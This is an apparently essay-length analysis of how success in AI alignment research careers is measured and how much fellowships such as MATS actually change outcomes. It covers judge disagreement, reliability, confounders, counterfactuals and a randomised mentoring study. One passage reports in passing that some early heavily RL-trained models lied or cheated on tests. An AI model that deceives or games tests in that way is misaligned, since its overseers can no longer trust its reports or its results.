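| Forum posts | Early ideas and theory | Quality, since posts need no peer review; authors who publish elsewhere | Independent researchers; members of the rationality community |
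| Mentors' ratings | Day-to-day work that leaves no public record | Work after the programme; differences between mentors' standards | People trained in the mentor's own style of research |
| Organisations founded | Jobs and projects that others rely on | Whether the organisation does good work; the contribution of its staff | People with management experience, savings or contacts among funders |
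| Reduced risk from AI | The purpose of the work | Nothing in principle, but nobody can observe it | None |

Getting a job is easy to verify, and many newcomers want one. But it depends on employers' preferences as well as ability. If employers favour people with doctorates, those people will get more jobs even when their research is no better, and a study that counts jobs will make the degree look more useful for research than it is. Alumni give mixed evidence about what helped them. According to MATS, those in the 2025 survey credited professional connections and a stronger CV more often than new skills. In the 2024 survey, which asked specifically about hiring rounds, 49% said the fellowship had improved their skills and 38% said it had given them a record employers could easily assess.

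The share of alumni with a publication can depend heavily on whether forum posts count. The *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* reports that LessWrong posts were the most common type of publication in the 2024 survey (45%). An academic count would omit these posts. If the 45% is a share of all respondents, the share with a publication would fall from 68% to 23% if none of those people had published anything else. It would stay at 68% if all of them had also written a paper.

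The *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* reports that 75% of scholars had published a paper, forum post or codebase. Of those, 57% had work accepted at a conference, or about 43% of the whole group.

The stricter count is not necessarily better. According to *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy*, a preprint server twice rejected Neel Nanda's work on grokking, in which a neural network suddenly learns to generalise long after it has memorised its training data. An updated version later earned a spotlight at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. On the other hand, a forum post can have no lasting effect. One respondent to the 2024 survey wanted their work to interact with other people's efforts, not just "get some LW upvotes".

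Mentors can judge unpublished work, but they may not distinguish much between scholars. In winter 2023–24, their average rating was 8.1 out of 10 for how strongly they believed a scholar should receive support to continue, which leaves little room for the best scholars to stand out.

Some useful work appears in none of the usual counts. About a fifth of respondents to the 2024 survey reported other kinds of impact. One had organised two conferences. Another had interested people at their university in alignment, and their adviser was about to offer a course on safety.

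Alignment research is supposed to reduce risk from AI, but nobody can observe how much any researcher has reduced it. If a disaster doesn't happen, there is no record of who prevented it, and much of the research concerns systems that do not yet exist. Other measures of success are substitutes for this one, and people can reasonably disagree about how good each is.

### Two researchers who swap places

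In this invented example, Ana is a doctoral student in machine learning, and Ben is a former philosopher who does independent research.

| | Conference papers | Citations | Forum posts | Mentor's rating (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3 | 90 | 1 | 6 |
| Ben | 0 | 10 | 9 | 8 |

Ana is ahead on papers and citations, while Ben is ahead on forum posts and his mentor's rating. Which of them has the higher combined score depends on the weights chosen. Ana leads by 10 points to 9 if a paper is worth three posts, but Ben leads by 9 points to 7 if it is worth two. In a study of many people like Ana and Ben, whether machine learning or philosophy looked like the better background would also depend on the weights.

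### The dispute over which research helps

Papers, jobs and good ratings are signs of success only if the research is worth doing. Alignment researchers disagree about which work is worthwhile more than researchers in most fields do, and some consider their colleagues' work useless or harmful.

One of the best-known disputes is about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. In RLHF, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and the first model learns to give answers that the second one scores highly.

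Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, defends that work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He argues that it is hard to work productively on the more difficult alignment problems without first trying basic solutions. More ambitious proposals, in which AI systems help people evaluate other AI systems, need many of the same techniques. Researchers also have to build ideas to learn which ones are practical. He does not claim all work on RLHF is useful, and thinks researchers should have to explain which important failures their work addresses.

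Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, argued against RLHF in the comments. He thought that ChatGPT had set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft, and that it had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in making AI more powerful. He attributed most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF, which he considered the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and the earlier GPT-3. If he is right, safety researchers helped develop a method that left them less time to solve the harder problems.

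Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was a conversational assistant that people could easily try, at a time when few had noticed how good language models had become. He thought that training on examples of good dialogue would have had a very similar effect.

Habryka and Christiano came close to agreeing about how much investment ChatGPT had added. Habryka estimated total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, and Christiano said he could probably accept that ChatGPT had added $10 billion to a total that large. Christiano guessed that without ChatGPT's release, advanced AI would arrive one to four weeks later. Habryka thought the extra money would do perhaps three to five times as much harm as other AI investment, because more of it would go directly towards human-level AI. He also thought there was some chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies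 much worse.

Their disagreement therefore depended on how much of ChatGPT's success was due to RLHF, how harmful a few weeks' acceleration would be, and how much researchers had learned from the method. New evidence on these questions may not resolve the dispute. For example, a commenter later wrote that Microsoft's first Bing chatbot had apparently not been trained with RLHF and behaved too badly to be a viable product. This supports both Habryka's view that RLHF was commercially important and Christiano's view that it fixed real problems.

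Researchers disagree about how much the good behaviour of current models proves. Jan Leike, who took over Christiano's team at OpenAI in 2021, argues in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that the problem increasingly looks solvable, although some early models trained with heavy reinforcement learning lied or cheated on tests. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, which began as a document for Anthropic staff, is more cautious. It describes most current language models as pretty well aligned, but argues that this does not mean the problem is solved.

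A judgment about a person can depend entirely on a judgment about their research agenda. For example, an engineer might have completed three RLHF projects and a mathematician one theory project. Two selectors agree that the theory project is worth 3 points and that each RLHF project is worth 10 points if the approach helps and −5 if it does harm.

The first selector thinks there is a 60% chance that RLHF helps. Each of the engineer's three projects is then worth 4 points on average (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5), for a total of 12. The second selector puts the chance at 20%, so each project is worth −2, the total is −6, and more projects like these would lower it further. The two selectors agree about what both candidates have done, but would hire different people.

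Comparisons between backgrounds also depend on which research agendas the evaluator favors, because different agendas attract people from different disciplines. A funder who thinks the field most needs mathematical theory will see more successes among mathematicians than a funder who thinks it most needs experiments. With junior researchers, selectors can partly avoid this by looking for skills useful in most agendas, such as designing a fair experiment or explaining a result clearly. This is harder with senior researchers, because choosing the right problem is a large part of their job.

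### How far judges agree

If experienced researchers usually agreed about which work was good, their ratings could still serve as a common measure. Baig, Joren and Benton tested this in *TASTE* (2026) while developing a benchmark at Anthropic to measure how well AI models judge safety research. They had a language model write 135 research proposals, three for each of 45 questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience then rated the proposals, four researchers to each question. The raters worked alone at first, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings.

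Before the discussions, a researcher's preference between two proposals matched that of a researcher in the other pair 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Afterwards, agreement across all 353 comparisons was 49%, so talking to one colleague did not generally bring researchers closer to the others. Agreement was higher, at 68%, in the 65 comparisons where the researcher was strongly confident.

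The final benchmark contains only clear cases, 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident about both and scored them at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree with these choices 77% of the time. The best AI model they tested, Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, so a selector could not yet avoid the problem by replacing human judges with a model.

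Baig and colleagues also classified the reasons for disagreement, using transcripts of the discussions. In 17% of cases, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9%, one did not know about relevant earlier work. More careful judges could avoid these mistakes. But 23% of disagreements arose from different expectations about, for example, how well a technique would generalise or how future AI systems would behave, and another 21% from different views about what makes a proposal valuable. These disagreements resemble the dispute over RLHF on a smaller scale, and more careful reading would not resolve them.

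Selectors may agree more about people than these researchers did about proposals. The same AI system wrote all the proposals, so many may have been similar in quality, and a short proposal reveals much less than working with someone for several months. Ten judges are also too few to represent the field.

Reviewers of finished papers seem to agree somewhat more. In 2021, NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, sent a random 10% of submissions to two separate committees. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) compares the results for 882 papers. The committees disagreed about whether to accept 23% of them, while random decisions at the same acceptance rate would have produced 35% disagreement. About half of the papers that one committee accepted were rejected by the other. The committees' average scores correlated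 at about 0.58.

The committees disagreed most about the best papers. One recommended 29 papers for special presentations and the other recommended 25, but only three papers were on both lists. A study that counts only the highest honours as success would therefore rely on some of the least consistent decisions. Authors were not much more consistent than reviewers, since co-authors in a related survey disagreed about a third of the time over which of their joint papers was better.

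An earlier NeurIPS experiment, in 2014, found 26% disagreement on 166 papers. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), the experiment's organisers attributed this to the subjectivity of reviewers' assessments. Both experiments are old and cover machine learning in general, but they tested real decisions on far more work than the TASTE benchmark did.

There is less evidence about judgments of people. The appendix to Chan's post includes a small exercise by an anonymous senior safety researcher, who listed people they had met before 2021 who were then junior or new to the field. The researcher tried to recall how promising each had seemed, then rated how promising each seemed now, often after looking up what they had done since. For the 60 junior people who already cared about AI safety when the researcher met them, the average change was 0.05 on a ten-point scale, with a standard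 deviation of 1.37.

The tiny average change does not mean that the first impressions were accurate, because rises and falls cancelled out. Most of the ratings were between 5 and 8, so 1.37 is a large change. The correlation r between the old and new ratings depends on how widely each set was spread. If both sets had the same standard deviation, s, then:

r = 1 − 1.37² / (2s²)

The post does not give s. The correlation was about 0.58 if s was 1.5, but only about 0.35 if s was 1.2. The two people who now seemed most promising had originally seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average".

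One researcher gave both sets of ratings, so the exercise cannot show whether different judges would agree. The researcher also had to guess the earlier ratings from memory, and may have remembered successful people as more promising than they had seemed. In that case, the real first impressions were less accurate than these figures suggest.

MATS asks mentors to rate fellows separately on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and mission alignment. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?*, part of its unsigned working analysis of selection, examines these ratings for 76 to 106 fellows in each of four cohorts. A single overall factor accounted for 60% to 69% of the variation, compared with about 25% if the four ratings had been unrelated. This implies an average correlation of roughly 0.47 to 0.59 between pairs of ratings.

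The analysis attributes this to a halo effect, in which a good overall impression raises every rating. That is plausible, but people who know more about AI safety may also do better research. When the same mentor gives all four ratings, these explanations are hard to tell apart.

MATS goes too far in concluding that predicting the overall rating is essentially the same as predicting any of the four ratings. A second factor accounted for another 21% to 23% of the variation. In three cohorts, scores on MATS's coding test were also almost uncorrelated with domain skill but negatively correlated with mission alignment, which could not happen if the ratings were interchangeable.

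The similarity of the four ratings does not show that they are reliable, because a mentor who misjudges a fellow may get all four wrong in the same direction. To find out how reliable the ratings are, MATS would need two mentors who know a fellow's work equally well to rate it independently.

### Random errors and shared biases

Reliability is the share of the variation in a measure that reflects real differences and not noise. Random errors in an outcome measure make background seem less important than it is, an effect known as attenuation:

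observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability

For example, if a trait has a correlation of 0.40 with real research ability, but ratings of that ability have a reliability of 0.5, the observed correlation will be:

0.40 × √0.5 ≈ 0.28

If ratings of ability are imperfect, a trait that accounts for 16% of the variation in ability could seem to account for only 8%. An analyst would then need about 98 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the relationship, compared with 47 if the ratings were perfect.

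If the correlation between the two NeurIPS committees is a good estimate of reliability, a true correlation of 0.40 would appear as about 0.30 when measured with the conference's scores. Averaging more judges' ratings brings the observed correlation closer to the true one if the judges' errors are independent. For example, if one judge's ratings have a reliability of 0.5, averaging four judges' ratings raises the reliability to 0.8, and the observed correlation rises from 0.28 to 0.36 when the true correlation is 0.40.

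However, more judges do not help if they all have the same bias. Chan writes that people's attitudes seem to change noticeably when someone mentions having worked with a high-status person. Suppose researchers with and without a degree from a famous university do equally good work, which deserves an average score of 6 out of 10 with a standard deviation of 1. If every judge adds half a point for the degree, 31% of those with it will score at least 7, compared with 16% of those without it, no matter how many judges there are.

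Random noise weakens a real relationship between background and success but does not, on average, create a false one, whereas judges who are swayed by credentials can. Correcting for attenuation would then exaggerate the false relationship. If the two groups in this example are the same size, the false correlation between the degree and the ratings is about 0.24, and an analyst who assumed a reliability of 0.5 would correct it upward to 0.34.

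Hiding the credentials from judges would remove this bias only if the credentials had not already affected the work. Beth Barnes, who has managed work trials, felt that people's performance often depended heavily on whether they worked from the office and how much attention she gave them. If managers give more attention to people from famous universities, those people may produce better work, and a judge who did not know their names would still rate it more highly.

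### Studying success without an agreed measure

Evidence on which backgrounds lead to success can be useful even though experts disagree about what success is, because many people who use it do not need a complete definition. A newcomer who needs a salary can learn from data on jobs, regardless of anyone's view of RLHF. A funder who has already chosen an agenda can judge researchers by how much they contribute to it.

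Analysts can draw more general conclusions by using several measures with different weaknesses. Suppose that a background makes no difference, but each of three measures has a 20% chance of favouring it because of some flaw. All three will favour it only 0.8% of the time if the flaws are independent, but 20% of the time if they have the same flaw. Job offers and mentors' ratings could easily share a bias towards famous universities. Agreement between them is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between either one and a measure such as papers at NeurIPS, where reviewers do not see the authors' names.

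Brass and colleagues studied MD-PhD programmes and found that grades and test scores did not predict any of four outcomes. Using several measures helps because someone who considers one of them a poor measure of success must still explain the other three results. But selection could bias the results on all four measures, so agreement between them cannot rule out this error.

Differences between measures can also help people decide whether to enter the field. If philosophers often wrote influential forum posts but rarely got jobs, a philosopher with savings might reasonably enter while one without savings stayed out. An analyst who saw only one of these measures would give one of the two philosophers bad advice. But testing many measures produces false positives, just as testing many predictors does, so analysts should choose their measures before they see the results.

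## Unobserved counterfactuals: what would have happened otherwise

Even if every judge agreed that a researcher had succeeded, her record would not show whether her doctorate or fellowship had made a difference. That depends on a counterfactual, which is what would have happened to the same person, programme or job if one thing had been different. Nobody can observe it directly, because someone who spent five years on a doctorate did not also spend them doing something else.

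People who ask what made the difference may mean any of three counterfactuals. A student wants to know whether the same person would have done as well with a different background. A fellowship's funder wants to know whether its fellows would have entered the field without it. For the field as a whole, it also matters whether someone equally good would otherwise have filled the same job.

Suppose 80 of a programme's 100 fellows get jobs in alignment. If 50 of them would have got one anyway, the programme changed 30 careers. If employers would have found equally good people for 20 of those 30 jobs, the field gained only 10 researchers. These figures would not show whether the fellows with a PhD did well because of the PhD.

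### Splitting a gap in two

Suppose that 70% of people with a PhD succeed in alignment research, compared with 50% of everyone else, and that the same PhD holders would have succeeded 65% of the time without the degree. The gap of 20 points then has two parts:

(70% − 65%) + (65% − 50%) = 5 points + 15 points

The degree adds 5 points. The other 15 come from differences that would have existed without it, such as greater ability or an earlier interest in the subject.

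A complete survey could measure the 70% and the 50% but not the 65%, and its results would be the same whatever that third figure was. If it were 50%, the degree would account for the whole gap, and if it were 72%, the degree would have slightly reduced its holders' chances.

The missing figure also depends on what the PhD holders would have done instead. They might have succeeded 65% of the time after five years as engineers at a safety organisation, but only 55% of the time after five years of independent research on grants. The degree would add 5 points compared with the job and 15 compared with the grants, so advice that a PhD helps is incomplete without the alternative. The 5 points apply only to people who chose to do a PhD. Someone who decided against one might gain nothing from it, or might gain more, perhaps because they lack contacts that most doctoral students already had.

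### Confounders and how well anyone has measured them

The 15 points in this example come from confounders, and an analyst who has measured a confounder can compare like with like. Suppose the only one is whether a person knew a potential mentor in the field before deciding about a PhD:

| | Share who knew a mentor | Success if they did | Success if they did not | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
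| PhD holders | 75% | 77.5% | 47.5% | 70% |
| Others | 25% | 72.5% | 42.5% | 50% |

PhD holders are 5 points ahead both among people who knew a mentor and among people who did not. Comparing within each group therefore gives the true effect of the degree.

Adjusting for access to mentors works only if that access is measured accurately. If a questionnaire records it wrongly for one person in five, the gap between people with and without the degree will be about 15.5 points within each recorded group. The analyst could truthfully report having adjusted for access to mentors and still make the degree look three times as useful as it is.

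Real careers have many confounders, and the records of most of them are poor.

| Factor | How it could affect both background and success | Existing measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Able students get into doctoral programmes and may do better research anyway | MATS has test and reviewers' scores for applicants, but these come after most of their education |
| Interest in AI safety | Committed people choose relevant degrees and keep applying after rejections | MATS asks applicants about their engagement with the subject |
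| Money | Savings pay for long degrees, unpaid work and gaps between grants | Almost none; MATS asked alumni whether they would have come without a stipend |
| Location | People in Berkeley or London meet researchers more easily | Public profiles often show it, but nobody seems to have related it to outcomes |
| Access to mentors | Mentors recommend degrees, suggest projects and help with jobs | MATS asked about contacts that alumni made through the programme, not earlier ones |
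| Year of entry | Early entrants faced less competition and a different mix of research | Programmes know each fellow's cohort |

Year of entry is the easiest of these to adjust for. Adjusting for contacts could make the estimate less accurate, because providing them is part of what the programme does. In the 2024 survey, 63% of alumni had met a research collaborator through MATS and 54% had met a mentor or adviser. Comparing only alumni with equally good contacts would therefore remove some of the effect under study.

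Comparing only people at the same employer is a similar mistake. Colleagues have much the same resources and managers, so the comparison misses any benefit a background has by helping people get hired there. Suppose that a PhD raises a person's chance of a job at a well-run lab from 20% to 40% and does nothing else, and that 80% of people at such labs succeed, compared with 40% elsewhere. The degree then raises the overall chance of success from 48% to 56%, yet colleagues with and without one do equally well. Collider bias can distort the comparison further and make a useful degree look harmful.

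### What the programmes have published

In 2026, an evaluator from outside the field examined the public claims of 17 AI safety talent programmes, including MATS and BlueDot. None had published a comparison group, not even a follow-up of rejected applicants. Every programme that mentioned a counterfactual based it only on what participants said. Only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims, and none had fixed its outcome measures before a cohort began. The evaluator checked each figure against the live page but used AI tools for the initial search, so the audit could have missed relevant reports.

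Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, says that the funder Coefficient Giving has investigated the programme's impact in detail several times but never shared the results publicly. ML4Good, which trains newcomers and was not among the 17, published its own assessment in response to the audit. The assessment has no comparison group, but ML4Good aims to have one for its next cohort.

*Where do AI safety fellows go?* reports that several fellowship leads strongly wanted a measure of counterfactual impact, which it calls the "Golden Egg" of research on fellowships. Such a measure would be hard to interpret because about a fifth of the people in the dataset had done more than one fellowship. For many fellows, the alternative to one programme may have been another, so closing a single fellowship might change few careers even if closing all of them would change many.

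We can learn little about a programme's effect from its placement rate without knowing how many participants would have found such work anyway. LASR Labs, another research programme, advertises that 90% of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security. If 82% of all its alumni would have done so without the programme, it raised the rate by 8 percentage points. A programme that placed only 20% of its participants, when 5% would have got there without it, would have raised the rate by 15 points.

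AI Safety Camp, which puts people into teams to work on research projects, is the only one of the 17 to have commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full. Arb Research, which carried it out, used survey answers and participants' later careers to estimate that 5–10% of participants had become AI safety researchers and would not have done so without the camp.

Arb doubted its own estimate because the camp attracts people already interested in AI safety, and some whose involvement rose sharply afterwards may not have needed it. Without a comparison group, Arb could not measure how often this happened, and the estimate may well be too high. It is still more informative than a placement rate because it tries to subtract the people who would have entered the field anyway. A small share can also be good value, since the camp costs only $60,000 to $300,000 a year.

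Jamie Bernardi, who used to run BlueDot's AI safety courses, wrote in 2024 that organisers will never know which of their students' later steps were due to the course, because people take it when they are already interested. That is true of any individual student, but a good comparison group can reveal the course's average effect.

### What alumni know about their own alternatives

Most of the available evidence consists of participants' opinions. The best-known figure is the 78% of alumni in the 2024 survey who thought their publication "possibly" or "probably" depended on MATS. MATS published only this combined figure, not how many alumni gave each answer. If "possibly" means a 25% chance and "probably" a 75% chance, the expected share of publications that depended on MATS could be anywhere from 20% to 59%.

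Alumni know things that outside analysts cannot find out, such as whether they had another offer or what they had planned to do. One respondent said they probably would not have gone into technical research without MATS, and was unsure whether the change was for the better. Another thought they might have improved more as an engineer if they had stayed in their machine learning job. These answers are useful because each describes a specific alternative.

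Nobody knows how employers they never approached would have treated them, or whether they would have finished a project alone. Alumni may also give a programme too much credit out of gratitude, especially when the programme itself is asking. Only 8% said that MATS had contributed nothing to their progress in job applications. Some alumni may instead credit themselves for what a mentor did.

The answers can also be hard to reconcile. One respondent who had organised two conferences ticked three boxes about MATS's influence: the outcome probably would not have happened without MATS, MATS sped it up by less than six months, and MATS sped it up by more than six months. These answers contradict one another unless they refer to different conferences.

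The finding that 30% of MATS alumni would have taken part without a stipend is sometimes cited as evidence that MATS mostly admits people who would have entered the field anyway, but the question was about losing the stipend, not the programme. People willing to take part unpaid are probably more likely than others to find another way into the field, but they may also have been willing because they expected the programme to help them a great deal. A fellow with savings might have managed easily without the stipend but never have found a mentor without MATS.

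In the working analysis of its 2025 survey, MATS rightly treats what alumni credit to the programme as their subjective view, "not a controlled estimate".

ARENA, a course that teaches machine learning skills for AI safety, asked its participants how long they would have needed to learn the material alone. The 33 people on its autumn 2024 course, chosen from about 350 applicants, estimated 10.2 weeks. The taught part lasted four weeks, one of them optional, so they believed they had saved about six weeks. Asking for a length of time is better than asking whether something would "possibly" have happened, because an analyst could test the answer by giving the same materials to people who did not attend. But the participants were still guessing about something they had not tried, and their estimates assume that they would have kept studying.

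People can already be committed to AI safety before a programme begins. On the first day of ARENA, participants rated their confidence that AI safety was the right field for them at 7.7 out of 10, and by the end this had risen only to 8.2. Four had full-time safety jobs by the end of the course, which lasted just five weeks, so some of them may already have been applying when it started.

### A randomised study of mentoring

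A programme with more suitable applicants than places can avoid relying on opinions by choosing among them at random. In *Effective and Scalable Programs to Facilitate Labor Market Transitions for Women*, Athey and Palikot (2026) did this with two programmes run by Dare IT, a Polish organisation that helps women enter the technology sector. In one, 151 mentors each picked two applicants they were happy to work with, and one of the two was chosen at random to be mentored for four months. Four of the chosen women found jobs before the start and withdrew, so their counterparts took their places. The researchers then used LinkedIn to see who had a technology job a year later.

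| | Women | In a technology job |
|---|---|---|
| Had a mentor | 151 | 61% |
| Picked by a mentor but not given a place | 147 | 46% |
| Eligible but not picked | 468 | 29% |

Mentoring raised the chance of a technology job by 15 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 4 to 26). The other programme was an online course, costing about $15 per person, in which women built a portfolio of work. Among 384 randomly assigned women, the course raised the chance by 11 points, from 27% to 38% (95% confidence interval about 2 to 21).

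The table gives real figures for the earlier decomposition. An evaluator who compared the mentored women with those whom no mentor had picked would find a gap of 32 points. Only 15 of these were due to mentoring, and the other 17 arose because mentors had picked women who were more likely to succeed anyway. Among the mentored women who found technology jobs, about three quarters (46 of every 61) would have found one without a mentor, assuming that mentoring did not prevent anyone from getting a job. An evaluator relying on an alumni survey could easily have credited the programme with all of their jobs.

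The split depends somewhat on how the researchers handled incomplete dates. In a month-by-month comparison that leaves out women who gave only the year they started a new job, the effect of mentoring is 9 points and the effect of selection is 24.

The mentors gave their places to people who benefited from the help. Athey and Palikot estimate that the programme led the applicants the mentors chose to find technology jobs 3.25 months sooner, a gain 48% larger than the 2.20 months it would have given applicants chosen at random. This estimate is less certain than the main result, because only applicants the mentors chose received mentoring and a statistical model had to predict how the others would have responded.

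Of the women picked by mentors with management experience, 38% would have found a technology job without help, and mentoring raised this by 26 percentage points. Of those picked by mentors without such experience, 55% would have found one without help, and mentoring made almost no difference. The first group of mentors may have been better at spotting people who needed help, or better at mentoring. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because mentors worked only with women they had chosen.

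Without mentoring, 54% of women with a scientific or technical degree found technology jobs, compared with 36% of those without one. Mentoring added about 4 percentage points for the first group and 23 for the second, which brought both to just under 60%. In a survey of mentored women alone, a technical degree would therefore seem to make no difference, although it was a good predictor among women without a mentor. The difference between the two effects of mentoring could be due to chance. It also fits poorly with another part of the study, in which an algorithm meant to select the applicants who would gain most from mentoring tended to choose women with technical degrees.

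The size of these effects probably does not carry over to alignment. Poland's technology sector had strong demand for labour and employed 250,000 people, hundreds of times as many as work in technical AI safety. The study measured whether women got a job, not how good their work was, and mentors could help by introducing them to employers, which might matter less in research. Dare IT was also much less selective than MATS. The warning about comparisons still applies, though. If the applicants mentors chose in Poland differed this much from other eligible applicants, MATS's fellows probably differ at least as much from the applicants it rejects.

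### Speeding up people who would have entered anyway

Kidd argues that much of this discussion misses the main goal of MATS, which he says is to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, and not only to find people who would otherwise never have got there. MATS therefore picks the strongest applicants and gives them mentors, computing power and support. He also thinks advanced AI may be only a few years away, which would make each month saved more valuable.

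Helping researchers start sooner is a reasonable aim, but measuring it still requires a counterfactual. The claim that MATS saved a researcher six months depends on when that person would have started without it. An evaluator would need to know how long fellows took to get their first safety job, and how long similar people took without the fellowship.

A single survey date would not be enough to measure the programme's effect. Suppose 60% of fellows have a safety job six months after the admission decision, compared with 40% of similar people who did not attend, and both groups reach 70% after two years. A survey at six months would show 20 extra careers for every 100 fellows, and a survey at two years would show none. If the gap opened and closed steadily, the programme would have added an average of 2.4 months of safety work per fellow.

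The existing evidence for acceleration comes from alumni. In the 2024 survey, 10% said that MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% by one to six months. At the low end of each range, that averages less than a month per respondent (0.10 × 6 + 0.14 × 1 = 0.74). This leaves out publications that would not have existed without MATS, and a few respondents could have gained much more than the average. Jesse Hoogland, for example, thought that research on developmental interpretability (how a model's internal structure forms during training) would probably have arisen anyway, but that MATS had accelerated it by more than a year.

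Kidd also argues that it is unlikely many fellows turned down a better offer to attend MATS. It pays less than a full-time job at a leading safety organisation and carries less prestige, so the best applicants would presumably take such a job if they could. But someone without an offer in June might have had one by September, while the fellowship was still running, so this argument doesn't establish how much time MATS saved, if any.

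Athey and Palikot's results give limited support to the strategy of picking the strongest people. In their model, choosing the applicants with the best prospects would have saved 2.27 months per person, compared with 2.20 for choosing at random and 1.94 for choosing those with the worst prospects. Strong candidates gained about as much time as anyone else, so MATS would be right to prefer them if a month of their work is worth several times as much. The Polish data do not cover research quality, so they cannot show whether it is.

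Kidd also points out that the most important results, such as new organisations, tend to appear 6 to 18 months after the fellowship, which is a long time to wait if advanced AI is close. But that period has already passed for MATS's older cohorts, so their careers could now be compared with those of applicants who narrowly missed a place, as the evaluator behind the audit has proposed.

### Whether someone else would have filled the job

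Even a perfect estimate of a programme's effect on its fellows would not show its effect on the field. If a fellow gets a job that would otherwise have gone to someone almost as good, the field gains only the difference between the two. The person who lost out may then take a job that another candidate would have got, and so on, until someone leaves the field or an employer creates a new post.

Competition for jobs can also distort a comparison with rejected applicants. Suppose 100 fellows and 100 equally able rejected applicants compete for the same 100 jobs. Without the programme, each group would get 50, but the fellows' new contacts help them get 60, which leaves 40 for the others. The comparison shows an advantage of 20 percentage points, although the fellows gained only 10 and the number of people in the field has not changed. This distortion was probably minor in Poland's large technology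 sector, but it could be serious in a field as small as alignment.

How easily employers could replace a fellow depends on what is in short supply. Weronika Żurek, who has reviewed the field's talent shortage, expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to complete research fellowships in 2026, at least twice the likely number of technical safety researchers. She finds that senior mentors, experienced operations staff and grantmakers are scarce. If she is right, an extra junior researcher may often take a job that someone else would have filled, while an extra person who can supervise five juniors could let an organisation hire more of them.

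Fellows who found organisations can also create jobs that might not otherwise have existed, so a count that assumes a fixed number of jobs would underestimate the programme's effect. Employers who trust a fellowship's selection process can also spend less time assessing applicants they don't know, which is valuable even if every fellow would eventually have found a job without the programme.

None of the 17 programmes has published evidence on whether employers had an equally good alternative to the person they hired. The closest evidence is from 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, which reported 15 headhunting placements in which the employer had not otherwise been considering the person it hired. This is better evidence than a list of placements, but the employers might still have hired someone else just as good.

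A background's value to the field can differ from its value to the person who has it. If half of all applicants have a machine learning degree, the degree might greatly improve one person's chances of being hired but add little to the field, because another applicant with the same degree could fill the job. An experienced manager might find fewer openings, but an organisation that turned that manager down might have no other suitable candidate.

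## What better data collection would require

Fellowships already collect much of the information missing from the evidence on alignment careers, including applicants' degrees, earlier jobs and reviewer scores. This information becomes hard to recover when a programme follows only the people it admits, asks about background years later, or chooses its measure of success after seeing the results.

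### A dataset of everyone who applied

A useful dataset would begin with every application in a round, including those that reviewers rejected at once.

| What to record | When | Error it would help to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Every application, with its scores and the decision | At the decision | Missing failures; range restriction |
| Degrees, discipline, earlier jobs, publications and route of entry | On the application form | Counting a later degree as background |
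| Savings, location and contacts in the field | On the application form | Confounding |
| Several outcome measures, published before the round opens | 6 months, 18 months, 3 years and 5 years after the decision | Picking the most flattering measure |
| What people who left are doing, and why they left | At the same dates | Survivorship bias |
| Ratings of research by people who cannot see the researcher's credentials | After 18 months and 3 years | Bias towards famous universities |
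| Response rates by background, for admitted and rejected applicants | With every result | Hidden non-response bias |

All the dates run from the admission decision because rejected applicants have no date on which they finished the programme.

A programme would not have to follow everyone. One the size of MATS, with 2,200 applicants of whom 600 reach the mentors, could follow those 600 and a random quarter of the other 1,600, or 1,000 people in total. Each person in the random quarter would then count as four. The outcomes in this table are invented:

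| | Applicants | Followed | Found in alignment work | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offered a place | 120 | 120 | 90 | 90 |
| Reached the mentors but got no offer | 480 | 480 | 120 | 120 |
| Rejected earlier | 1,600 | 400 | 20 | 80 |

The estimated success rate among all applicants is 290 out of 2,200, or 13%. Without the weighting it would be 23%. A study of fellows alone would miss more than two-thirds of the successes in this example. Paying everyone $50 to answer a short survey, as one person suggested in a 2026 discussion of these programmes, would cost the programme at most $50,000.

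Evidence from medical research supports a long follow-up. Haggerty and Fenton (2018), in *Outcomes of early NIH-funded investigators*, studied 1,496 researchers who won their first major grant from one of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) between 2003 and 2010. By 2016, 43% had failed to win another. First-time winners of these grants drop out fastest four to five years after the award, about when the money runs out. A survey after one year would have missed most of those who dropped out. First grants and contracts in alignment are often much shorter, so people may leave sooner, but a programme would need to follow them for more than 18 months to find out.

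Programmes would also have to agree on what to count. MATS advertises the share of its alumni who work directly in AI safety or security, while BlueDot advertises the share in "impactful roles", which it does not define. In a comment on *Where do AI safety fellows go?*, Clay estimated that about 4.5% of the alumni worked at frontier labs outside the safety teams. Two programmes with identical alumni could therefore report rates about 4.5 points apart if only one counted such people.

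Hiding credentials from raters takes some planning, because a public profile shows a person's degrees next to their job. One assistant could copy out the job title and employer, and another could decide whether the job counts as alignment work without seeing the degrees or the admission decision. Raters could read research without the author's name. They may still recognise a well-known paper, so the programme should ask whether they did.

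Employers could help show whether someone else would have filled the job. When they hire an applicant from the dataset, they could report who else reached the final stage and what they would have done without that applicant.

### Consent and the risk of identifying people

Applicants give a programme their data so that it can decide whether to admit them. Studying their careers is a different purpose, and European and British data protection law requires a legal basis for it. A programme could ask past applicants for fresh consent, or document a legitimate-interests assessment, which weighs the value of the research against its effect on applicants' privacy.

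Asking past applicants for fresh consent gives them more control, but those who were rejected years ago and have heard nothing since may ignore the request. The dataset would then have the same non-response problem as an alumni survey. In future rounds, a programme could avoid most of this problem by asking for consent on the application form, as long as reviewers cannot see who agreed.

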